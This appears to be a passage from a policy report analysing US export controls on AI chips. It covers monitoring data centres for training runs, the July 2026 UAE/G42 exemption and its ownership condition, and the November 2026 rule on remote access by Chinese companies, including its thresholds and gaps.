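| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, nine chip models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cable of one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with the extra test |
| Kimpson | Power cable of one H200 | At least 99.9% of training flagged | None of one disguised run detected, after tampering with the recording |
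| Kimpson and colleagues | Building supply, simulated | At least 96% detected, 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute periods; 87% of runs within a day |

These results make it hard to argue that providers can't tell what their machines are doing. The evidence suggests that a provider could probably detect a large, sustained training run, because the known disguises are expensive and would have to be kept up for weeks. But the results come from single chips or simulations, and the methods may work less well in a real building with hundreds of tenants, many of them training models legally. A meter on the building's supply would detect the legal training too and couldn't show which tenant was responsible. Batteries between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the rhythm of the power draw, and an operator might install them simply to protect the electricity grid.

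### What encryption hides

Most tenants encrypt the data they send to a provider, but the provider can still see how much data arrives, when, and what address it seems to come from.

Confidential computing protects data while the chip is working on it, for instance by encrypting the chip's memory. This rules out any check that relies on reading the model or its training data, and it makes readings that pass through the tenant's software harder to trust. The provider can still count chip-hours and measure the current in the power cable. Confidential computing can also produce a signed record of which software is running, so a provider could require tenants to run approved software. That would work better for a bank that runs one program for years than for a research company that rewrites its code every day.

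The larger limit, unrelated to encryption, is that none of the four experiments tried to tell a civilian model from a military one, or a language model from a recommendation system, which also has to be trained. A power meter also can't reveal that ParentCo owns NewCo. The size of a workload is an unreliable guide to its danger too. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may need fairly little computing power.

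### Privacy, cost and the reasons not to ask

Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as preserving privacy because it never touches a customer's model or data. That seems fair for nine readings taken a second apart, but faster measurements reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover the structure and weights of models and even users' text. A probe that takes 10 million measurements a second might therefore collect trade secrets along with evidence of training. However, their detector worked almost as well after they thinned the data 256-fold, so a regulator could insist on a slower probe. Identity checks also reduce privacy, because they leave cloud companies holding personal details of directors and owners.

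Collecting the built-in readings adds almost nothing to a program's running time, whereas detailed profiling, which Rahman and Tajdari rejected, can add 1,200 to 5,300 per cent. External probes require access to every machine they monitor, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need to monitor on site. Tracing a customer's owners takes skilled staff, but the expense is small for a large order. A $50,000 investigation of NewCo, for example, would be about 0.1 per cent of the $44 million rental.

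The possible loss of the $44 million is a much bigger deterrent. A provider that discovers ParentCo may have to give up the order, and a competitor that asks fewer questions can take it. Before November 2026, the provider could usually keep an ordinary commercial customer from China, but knowing about the Chinese parent would make it harder to plead ignorance if the customer turned out to be working for military intelligence. The ban on self-blinding is meant to remove this advantage of ignorance. It works against a manager who tells staff in writing not to ask, but less well against a company with a short sign-up form.

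Commercial interests also affect how a provider would use technical monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to set the monitoring to catch every training run, while a provider would tolerate some missed runs to avoid bothering legitimate customers. Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald warn that some companies required to report customers above a certain size may fail to notice when a customer reaches it.

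Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose that the private auditors they want for inspections also check how much computing power a provider has supplied to each customer. For NewCo's order, an auditor could compare the provider's chip-hours with the reseller's customer list, records that the two companies did not want to share. BIS could make the audits a condition of future chip purchases, which a provider that wants to expand would probably accept. A reseller owns no chips and doesn't need to buy any, so the provider would have to require the audits in its contract with the reseller and risk losing the reseller's business.

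## July 2026: American ownership as a condition for Emirati companies

Audits, customer lists and power meters only work if somebody keeps checking a data centre for as long as it runs. In July 2026 BIS tried a different approach with G42. It exempted the company's AI chips from licensing until a set date, and indicated that G42 could keep the exemption past that date by becoming American-owned.

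The rule took effect on 10 July and appeared four days later in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 (countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (countries of concern for missiles) to A:5, the group of close partners.

That upgrade "does not by itself free up AI chip exports", as Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* points out. Outside a few country groups, BIS generally no longer enforces the licence requirement for the most advanced chips. The UAE had just left those groups, so BIS wrote an exception to go on enforcing the requirement there. An ordinary Emirati company therefore still needs a licence for chips that a Polish company can order freely. The exemption covers only buyers that BIS has approved:

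| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under Strategic Trade Authorization | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | |
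| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Only if BIS adds them | Only if BIS adds them | |

Unlike the January 2025 rule, this one sets no cap on quantities, according to Eastland and King's *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*.

The company that takes delivery and "all end users" must be on the list. The EAR define an end user as someone abroad who receives the item and uses it, so a tenant who logs in from Shanghai is not one, because the tenant receives no chip. On the reasoning that BIS had followed since 2009, G42 could rent its machines to companies that BIS had never approved. The separate controls on weapons and military intelligence uses still applied.

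### A deadline with a way round it

The condition that G42 and Core42 become American appears only in the explanation that precedes the rule. BIS writes there that if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to keep their approval. The binding text doesn't mention American companies. It ends both approvals on that date "absent subsequent notice by BIS". So BIS could extend G42's approval even if the company were still entirely Emirati, and it would apparently have to issue a notice to keep the approval in force even if G42 had become American.

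The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on an application, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which helped judge applications under the 2024 data centre programme, have no stated role.

BIS can enforce the end date by requiring a licence for any chip shipped afterwards. It has less power to compel the change of ownership, because G42 can refuse, apply for licences in the ordinary way and hope that the administration still wants the partnership.

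The timing also favours G42. It can buy without limit for nearly nine months before it has to change anything, and the rule does not require it to return or switch off those chips if its approval ends. Electricity is likely to restrict it more than the law does. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January that the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of the Stargate site online, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026). At Heim's figure of two kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts could power 100,000 chips. Just Security's estimate of 35,000 Blackwells per 100 megawatts gives 70,000. Either way, a large cluster could be running before the deadline, with several years of useful life left.

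The Emirati government's own exemption has no end date, so a ministry could keep buying AI chips even if G42 lost its approval. BIS excluded state-owned corporations and government contractors from the exemption, which should stop the ministry from handing the chips to G42, but the ministry could still run its own data centre without an American owner.

### What "U.S. company" could mean

BIS did not define the term, which has at least four possible readings. G42 could satisfy some of them without much change to who runs it.

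**Incorporation** would be the easiest change. G42 could register a new parent company in Delaware and keep its present owners and managers. The parent would be a US person, and a US court could order it to hand over records. But an Emirati subsidiary that still ran the machines would not become a US person just because its parent was one, which may be why BIS wants both G42 and Core42 to become US companies.

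BIS refers to **headquarters** elsewhere in the same rule, where it calls Microsoft and the other seven companies "U.S.-headquartered". An American headquarters would put executives and documents within reach of investigators, provided that the decision-makers work there. For Chinese companies, BIS also considers where the ultimate parent is based. By that standard, an office in Washington would not make G42 American as long as its ultimate parent was in Abu Dhabi.

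The Emiratis seem to have **majority ownership** in mind. According to Just Security, their officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". But owning most of the shares does not always bring control. Suppose ten American funds each held 5.1 per cent of G42 and one Emirati shareholder held the other 49 per cent. If one fund abstained, the Emirati shareholder could outvote the other nine by 49 to 45.9. G42 could also issue non-voting shares to Americans, giving them most of the profits but no say in decisions.

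**Control of the board** would have the most direct effect on how the company is run, because directors can dismiss the chief executive, order an audit or make the company stop serving a customer. That control would depend largely on who appointed the directors and whether the Emirati shareholders could remove them.

None of the four would give the US government a vote. The government would need a share with special rights or a separate agreement with the company to get one, and the rule provides for neither.

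### Ownership compared with a licence condition

A licence condition applies to particular chips and can specify exactly what the buyer must do. Ownership affects everything the company does, including how it uses chips it already has, but doesn't itself impose specific requirements.

| What Washington may want | Licence condition | G42 incorporated or headquartered in the US | American majority or board |
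|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out Chinese tenants | Yes, if BIS writes it in | Only if US law already forbids them | If the owners choose to |
| See customer records | Yes, if the licence requires reports | By court order, which may conflict with Emirati law | The directors can see them, and Washington has to ask the directors |
| Punish a breach | Fines, no more chips | The same, with executives and assets within reach | Also pressure on the owners' other businesses |
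| Replace the managers | No | No | Yes, by a vote |
| Keep its hold after the last delivery | While the condition is in force | While the company stays American | Until the owners sell |

Chinese tenants are the most important row. Renting to ordinary Chinese customers was still lawful in the summer of 2026, so an American G42 could have done it, and its new shareholders would have had the usual reasons to want the revenue. BIS did not rely on nationality in 2024, when it reportedly wrote limits on such users into Microsoft's own licence. American ownership makes it easier to enforce whatever rules exist, but somebody has to write the rules. (BIS returned to remote users that November.)

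Ownership has one clear advantage over the threat to withhold future supplies, because American shareholders and directors would remain liable under US law even if G42 never bought another chip. However, American ownership would not change the host state's power over the site.

### The talks on selling G42

In July the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). On 4 September Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, partly to secure chips after April 2027. The options included an American majority shareholder and a new company set up in the United States. TNW, which relays the report, adds that nothing was final and that G42 would not comment on confidential discussions. Bloomberg had also reported separate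 talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors, according to AGBI's *AI giants Humain and G42 look to raise outside capital*. No sale had become public by early December.

The second option is a little odd because a new American company would not be one of the two that BIS told to become American. G42 might therefore have to transfer its chips or business to the new company, or ask BIS to add that company to the list.

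G42 already has American shareholders, including Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, and BIS evidently did not think this made it a US company. Majority American ownership would improve G42's chances with future administrations, but it would not give the company a right to buy chips. TNW goes too far when it argues that majority ownership is attractive because it never needs renewing and "converts a licence into a property right". BIS made this rule without asking for public comment and could take a company off the list in the same way. The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited how many chips even Microsoft could place in the UAE.

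### The government's reasons

BIS presented the rule mainly as a reward for an ally. It cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, its help in the war against Iran, and investments in the United States that BIS valued at over $1 trillion. It also praised the UAE's export controls and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) added in a press release that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its domestic AI spending with investment in American AI infrastructure.

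The official at the UAE post may have a heavy workload. On the day the rule appeared in print, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee that his agency's enforcement resources were "spread too thin", with 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad when it wanted 65. A small agency has good reason to prefer a short list of trusted buyers to many licence applications, and BIS expected the rule to save it about 50 applications a year across all kinds of goods. But some of those applications were for AI chips, and licensing them gave BIS a chance to set conditions on the sales.

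G42's monitoring might replace some of what BIS gave up. In February, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system that would let American officials confirm that all use of its clusters complied with US rules. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes a more cautious State Department statement from April that G42 and its American partners "are exploring" such a system. The same statement made continued access to chips depend on "demonstrable security compliance". The July rule requires neither the system nor any proof of compliance, so G42 could apparently drop the project without breaking a condition of its approval.

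Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, answered critics after an appearance at the Aspen Security Forum, calling some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate" and arguing that the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). He has a point about some of the coverage, since accounts of an end to licensing in the UAE overlook the companies that still need a licence (Squire Patton Boggs, 2026, *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*). There is also a reasonable security argument for the list, because it steers chips towards a few large companies that BIS knows and can remove from it. The argument would be more persuasive if those companies had to report who was renting the chips.

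### What did the United States get?

Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in Just Security that the United States got very little in return. In their view, the earlier limits on remote access from China disappeared when G42 no longer needed a licence. They also expect model weights to become harder to protect from theft, because the US government now has less visibility and less legal authority. They find no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concession on its relations with China or Russia.

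The rule does not mention the earlier licences, whose terms remain unpublished, so some old conditions might still apply to chips that G42 had already received. The critics are right that new chips, which need no licence, carry no licence conditions. But they make the change sound more permanent than it is. G42's approval runs out in April 2027, and Washington could ask for customer checks then, although G42 would already have received many of the chips.

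Chris McGuire, the former White House official, who had moved to the Council on Foreign Relations, warned that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China" and that sales there would worsen an extreme shortage of AI chips in the United States and slow American construction. The second objection is strong as long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, because each chip sold to Abu Dhabi then leaves one fewer for the United States. The UAE's matching investments in American data centres don't solve this, because they add to the demand for chips. But some of the chips in Abu Dhabi will serve American companies such as OpenAI, so those companies won't lose all of that computing power.

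Andrew Feldman, who runs the American chipmaker Cerebras, whose chips G42 has sought to buy, replied in effect that allies should stay "within our technology ecosystem". The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Commercial Attaché Discusses A:5 Designation, Pax Silica, and Expanding U.S.-U.A.E. Investment* quotes the UAE's commercial attaché promising loyalty: "We are not hedging". Leber and his co-authors cite MGX's investment in a Paris data centre anchored by the French AI company Mistral as a sign that Abu Dhabi is keeping other options open. The investment is weak evidence of disloyalty and has nothing to do with China.

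### The Trump family's business with G42's chairman

Many of the rule's opponents also suspect that the decision was not about security at all. Sheikh Tahnoon had bought a 49 per cent stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, days before the January 2025 inauguration. In a letter, two House Democrats put the Trump family's proceeds at about $187 million (Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove, 2026). *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (Warren, 2026) attributes $263 million to the president himself.

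The House letter asks whether the Departments of State, Energy and Defense approved the rule, and what the UAE had changed to reduce the risk of diversion. Kessler testified that he had not discussed the UAE's export restrictions with World Liberty or the president's family, but he did not say whether Commerce Secretary Lutnick had. An August letter to Lutnick from the Senate Banking Committee cites a Politico report that staff had warned of major security risks and that the White House went ahead anyway.

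None of this proves that the payments bought the rule. In a report, the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff counted at least ten policy actions that helped the UAE after the investment, but said only that these "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme. Helberg had already rejected that suggestion in February, saying that the administration wanted to export AI chips in any case. His explanation is plausible given the administration's general support for chip sales, and the UAE's recent help in a war is another possible reason for the rule. The conflict of interest is still serious, because the administration could have published its assessment of G42 to show that it had decided on security grounds.

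### What Saudi Arabia and Israel may ask for

Just Security expects Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel to seek the same treatment, and doubts that Washington can keep favouring the UAE. The benefits would vary by country. Israel would mainly gain easier access to other sensitive goods, because BIS already does not enforce the chip licence requirement for Country Group A:6, a second tier of partners that includes Israel.

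Saudi Arabia has more to gain in chips. Humain still needs licences, and it has talked of 600,000 chips over three years, far more than its November 2025 approval covers. If BIS asked for American ownership in return, the Saudi state would have to give up control of the company it created to lead its AI plans. Humain has considered a stock market listing, but selling a minority of its shares to the public would not make it American under any of the stricter readings. Riyadh could instead ask for the exemption that the Emirati ministries received, which has no end date and does not require a sale.

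## November 2026: the US rule on remote access

Four months after it exempted G42's chips from licensing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted how much computing power a data centre may rent to Chinese companies, whoever owns the data centre. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applied immediately and the public could comment afterwards, until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to issue the 132-page rule without the usual consultation.

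Companies had some warning of the rule. Tom's Hardware had reported that officials might share a draft with industry as soon as September. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

BIS stated in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told TNW, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS must still interpret the rule, decide on licence applications and catch violations.

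### The new end-use control

The main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, is an end-use control, so it applies in every country. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers AI chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to significant computing power. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Country Group D:5 or Macau, and in practice most are Chinese.

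The control covers "direct or indirect" access, so a provider can't avoid it by selling through a reseller. It also covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so a provider would probably need a licence to serve a Thai company with Thai owners that trains a model for a developer in Shanghai. According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies to servers, software and technology as well as chips.

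BIS will judge applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so Chinese companies can still rent American chips abroad if BIS approves. BIS can also attach conditions to the licence, as it did for Microsoft's data centre in the UAE. It previously couldn't do this in Malaysia and Japan because there was no licence to attach conditions to.

The new rule controls the shipment and use of the chips. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export, and under its 2009 letter, a provider ships nothing to its tenant. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position considerably without entirely overturning it.

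Because the control attaches to the chip, BIS can claim authority over providers that it could not regulate before. CSET's 2023 example was a French company with a data centre in Indonesia. That company may now need a US licence to serve a large Chinese tenant, if its chips are subject to the EAR. BIS would struggle to collect a fine from a firm with no business in the United States, but it could put the firm on the Entity List.

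### Who has to know what

"Knowledge" has its usual meaning in the EAR, so awareness of a high probability is enough. Morrison Foerster notes that the control applies to what a party knows at the time of the transaction. A server maker that properly checked its customer in March would not become liable if the customer signed up a Chinese tenant in June, but the customer might.

Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must now carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. In May 2025, BIS only advised sellers to ask about these things.

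The duty to investigate is broader than the licence requirement. Suppose a Singaporean start-up has its head office in Singapore, a Singaporean majority owner and a Chinese investor with 30 per cent of the shares. A provider has to look for the Chinese investor, but the start-up would ordinarily fall outside the control because neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent is in China. The provider would still have to consider whether the start-up was working for its Chinese investor.

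BIS also barred companies from relying on the usual 25 per cent allowance for US content in foreign-made products when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use, according to Morrison Foerster. The change will seldom matter for an ordinary AI server, because the chips make up so much of the price. It could matter for a complete prefabricated data centre, where the building, cooling and power equipment reduce the chips' share of the price.

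### What 12 million TPP can train

A "significant" amount of computing power is anything over 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. The H100 scores about 15,800 and the B200 about 36,000, which gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

That many B200s would fit into 42 servers of eight chips each.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it took 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, a language model that it released in December 2024. It used H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s but have slower links. With 760 H100s, the same run would take:

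2,800,000 ÷ 760 ≈ 3,700 hours, or about five months

A Chinese company could therefore stay just under the threshold and train a model that would have been among the best freely available ones two years earlier. DeepSeek's total leaves out its earlier experiments, so developing such a model from scratch would take longer. The newest models are out of reach because 760 H100s, running at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations.

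TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long the customer rents the chips. A customer who rents 700 H100s for a year gets 6.1 million chip-hours, enough to train V3 twice, and stays below the threshold, while one who rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend gets only 48,000 chip-hours and exceeds it. A limit on chip-hours would correspond better to what a company can train, but a provider might not learn until months later that a customer had reached it. With a limit on speed, the provider can decide whether a customer is over the threshold before giving it access.

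The threshold is low compared with the deals that journalists uncovered in 2025 and 2026:

| Chinese tenant | Approximate H100 equivalent | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed company, Malaysia | 2,400 | 3 |
| INF Tech, Jakarta | 5,800 | 8 |
| Tencent, Osaka (if it had the whole cluster) | 37,500 | 49 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia (planned) | 90,000 | 118 |
| Alibaba's Apex, through Megaspeed | 190,000 | 250 |

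All of these tenants would have exceeded the limit, even the company whose engineers carried hard drives to Kuala Lumpur. BIS evidently meant to target companies that train models or run them at large scale, but not small Chinese businesses that rent a few servers.

How to add up computing power across customers is less clear. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of access for "companies". If a provider has eight unrelated Chinese tenants with 100 H100s each, none comes near the threshold, but their combined 800 H100s exceed it. A cautious provider would count them together. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and how to calculate the total as key issues for public comments, and suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

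### When the tenant changes and the chips stay

Suppose a provider in Osaka buys 2,000 H100s for a Japanese university to use. A year later the university leaves and a company from Beijing starts using the chips, which are still in the same place and still belong to the provider.

BIS treats this as a transfer that needs a licence, because a change of end use can be an in-country transfer and the new control makes supplying a Chinese company above the threshold a separate end use. Morrison Foerster adds that the licence requirement applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. Reselling the chips therefore does not remove the restriction.

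The provider can credibly object that it has kept the chips and used them to provide computing power throughout. The end user has not changed either, because a tenant in Beijing never receives the chips. But a change of end use is enough, and who benefits from a machine can reasonably be part of its use. BIS had already reasoned this way in May 2025, when it warned that using existing chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence might need a licence. This reasoning is stronger for weapons than for an ordinary chatbot, because a weapons programme clearly differs from normal commercial use. The rule is too new for a court to have tested it.

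Enforcement is also difficult in practice because the only trace of a new tenant is an account in the provider's own system, without the customs forms and invoices that a shipment generates. BIS will usually learn of the tenant if the provider applies for a licence, an informant comes forward or investigators look at the records.

The rule puts the duty on "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer". If an investment fund owns the chips and another company runs them, each may assume that the other has applied. They would be wise to state in their contract which of them will apply, and to give the operator the right to refuse a tenant.

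### Ninety days for existing customers

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions".

The legal design may explain why that penalty is oddly mild. A provider that keeps the same tenant on the same machines exports nothing and changes no use, so there may be no transaction for a licence requirement to apply to. BIS can still deny the provider more chips. A growing company will therefore probably apply for a licence or drop the customer, but one that already has all the chips it wants could be tempted to keep renting to a large Chinese tenant until the hardware is obsolete.

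Morrison Foerster warns that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that Chinese companies used remotely. BIS might, for example, argue that some of these providers broke the old rules. Since 2023 exporters have needed a licence for chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China, and a provider that ordered 2,000 chips to fill one Chinese tenant's contract arguably bought them for that tenant. But this reading would be hard to reconcile with what BIS said in 2023, when it acknowledged that Chinese users could rent chips abroad and said only that it was considering a response.

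If a shipment was already on its way when the rule took effect, a separate clause lets the exporter complete it within 30 days under the previous rules, subject to certain conditions.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which video a user sees next. BIS considers them less of a security threat. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. BIS mentions it directly after the 90-day deadline, so existing recommender systems are probably exempt too.

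A provider will have trouble checking that a tenant qualifies for the exemption for recommendation systems. These systems run on the same chips as language models, and engineers increasingly build both from the same kinds of neural network. Power measurements can't distinguish the two, because both need training. The provider could ask for a signed declaration, inspect the software if the tenant allows it, or look for the steady stream of short requests that a live online shop produces. None of these would reliably catch a company that uses 5,000 chips for recommendations on weekdays and trains a language model at weekends.

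If the tenant did switch and the provider knew, the provider would need a licence for the new use. An honest provider therefore has to keep asking questions after accepting the exemption.

### Five countries that need a licence again

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The four Asian countries all appeared in the Megaspeed records or the smuggling investigations. Brazil's inclusion is more surprising because the best-known cases did not involve it. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

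Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement. Stan says the exemption is conditional on monthly reports, which Morrison Foerster says the exporter must file. Microsoft can therefore receive chips at a data centre in Johor without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor there needs one even if all its tenants are local hospitals. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who called for approved operators in 2025, now has a strong way to steer chips towards American companies in these five countries.

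The exemption covers only the country requirement, so the end-use control would still apply if Microsoft rented more than 12 million TPP in Johor to ByteDance. BIS can learn from the reports where American companies put their chips, but a count of chips would not show who rents them.

Japan is not on the list, although Tencent reportedly used a large cluster there. A Japanese provider can keep ordering chips freely as long as it does not know they will serve Chinese companies above the threshold. The same is true in India. A dishonest company can avoid the scrutiny of a licence application by setting up in a country that BIS has not yet listed.

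The five-country requirement also affects chip designers. Chip factories must presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips subject to the controls unless they can show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country that needs an AI chip licence. A Singaporean designer may therefore have more to prove before TSMC will make its chip. BIS wants to stop companies from getting advanced chips made through a third country, as Huawei did through Sophgo.

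### Threats against countries that tolerate evasion

BIS announced that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and named several possible consequences:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a worse position in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the people and companies involved

BIS already has some of these powers. It can require licences and move countries between groups, and in July it moved the UAE to a more favourable one. Import restrictions are a much broader threat, because they could hurt a country's furniture or semiconductor exporters if its government does little about a few dishonest cloud companies.

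BIS's summary does not explain what counts as tolerating evasion. The vagueness gives Washington room to negotiate, but it also makes the threat harder to comply with. A host government doesn't know whether it has to inspect data centres, prosecute front companies or just answer American requests. Renting to a Chinese company may also be legal under the host country's own law.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

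The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had announced 18 months earlier that it would not enforce. It removes the country quotas, the approval system built around them and several licence exceptions.

The interim had been confusing because the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had abandoned, remained in print and included some earlier requirements that BIS still wanted to enforce. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* gives the example of the test based on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent, which BIS introduced in 2023 and the AI Diffusion Rule later moved to another part of the EAR. In May 2026, BIS had to explain that the test was still in force because it was older than the abandoned rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The same guidance told bona fide data centre operators that they did not have to stop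 using their chips.

BIS kept one of the AI Diffusion Rule's exceptions, for chip manufacturing. According to JD Supra, it lets private companies receive chips for development, production or storage before delivery to customers outside D:5 and Macau. Without it, a company might need a licence each time it moved unfinished products between factories.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have limited renting to Chinese companies for training runs of 10^26 operations or more. A buyer using one of its exceptions would have had to send BIS a certification before the first shipment if the order exceeded 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The November rule has no quotas for friendly countries, but it restricts Chinese tenants from about 760 H100s upwards and covers running models as well as training them.

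In February 2026 Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) observed that the administration was still applying many of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule's security and customer checks, country by country or case by case. Its examples were the Gulf licences and the sales of H200s to China.

### Three ways to stay outside the control

A company could stay under the threshold by spreading its work over unlinked sites. The threshold applies to one data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a Chinese company rented 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, no provider would exceed the limit, but the company would have 7,500 chips. It could train DeepSeek-V3 in about 16 days if the sites worked together perfectly,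 and somewhat more slowly in practice because of the distance between them. Newer training methods make this more realistic than it was in 2023.

The tenant would have to connect the sites itself, and it isn't obvious whether that makes them "linked". BIS could also treat deliberate splitting as evasion, which the EAR forbid. But it would first have to find out that the ten customers, perhaps using different names, were one company, and the providers have no duty to share customer information with each other.

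**Renting inside the United States.** The new control seems not to apply if an American company installs chips in Virginia and rents them to a company in Beijing. It covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, all of which involve a foreign country, and these chips never leave the United States. One passage of the rule does refer to data centres "wherever located", which read literally would include Virginia, but others refer to "overseas" data centres. Older limits on helping weapons programmes do apply to such rentals.

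This leaves Chinese companies freer to rent computing power in the United States than in Malaysia. There is some logic to the difference, since American courts have jurisdiction over the provider and the government can have the service stopped. In 2023, Heim and Egan valued renting for these reasons. But a model trained in Virginia is just as useful in Beijing as one trained in Malaysia. If the rule is meant to deny Chinese companies computing power, the exception is unlikely to be deliberate.

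**Using somebody else's model.** A Chinese company can send questions to a model that another company runs. This uses computing power, but the Chinese company doesn't control the chips and can't train its own model on them. BIS says it wants to restrict computing power used for "training or running" advanced models, and the words "indirect access" are broad enough to cover such use. But Wiley points out that BIS has long held that foreigners aren't receiving an export when they use software on an American server without being able to download it. Applying the control to hosted models would be a big change for BIS to make without explaining it.

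Few customers would reach the threshold in any case. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. With 100 billion parameters, 760 H100s at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed could handle:

760 × 990 trillion × 0.4 ÷ 200 billion ≈ 1.5 million tokens a second

That is about 130 billion tokens a day, far more than most companies use. An internet company that built a popular product on the model could use that many.

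### Chinese customers in the UAE

Critics complained that the July rule had removed the limits on Chinese users for new chips sent to G42. The November rule appears to restore some of those limits. End-use controls normally apply in addition to destination rules, so a buyer exempt from licensing because of its country or its place on an approved list can still need a licence because of how it uses the chips. The July rule likewise left the controls on weapons and military intelligence uses in place.

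If so, G42 needs a licence to supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies. That limit is less than 1 per cent of the processing power of the 35,000 GB300s it was allowed to buy in November 2025. The same limit should apply to Microsoft's sites in Abu Dhabi, and to new Chinese customers using chips that G42 received earlier.

The new limit is looser than the one Microsoft reportedly accepted in 2024, which barred anyone from using its Emirati chips to train models for people from D:5 countries. The new limit has a threshold, exempts recommendation systems, and depends on what G42 knows about its customers. It also doesn't give BIS regular customer reports. G42 has to recognise a restricted tenant and apply for a licence, and if it doesn't, BIS may hear nothing.

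### Malaysia's reaction

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Investors reacted to the US rule within a day, and shares in MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 per cent on 17 November, according to local press reports cited in EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

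The government's first response was cooperative. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply. He said he would notify all 117 approved data centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Companies called for better guidance on the licence requirements, according to The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026).

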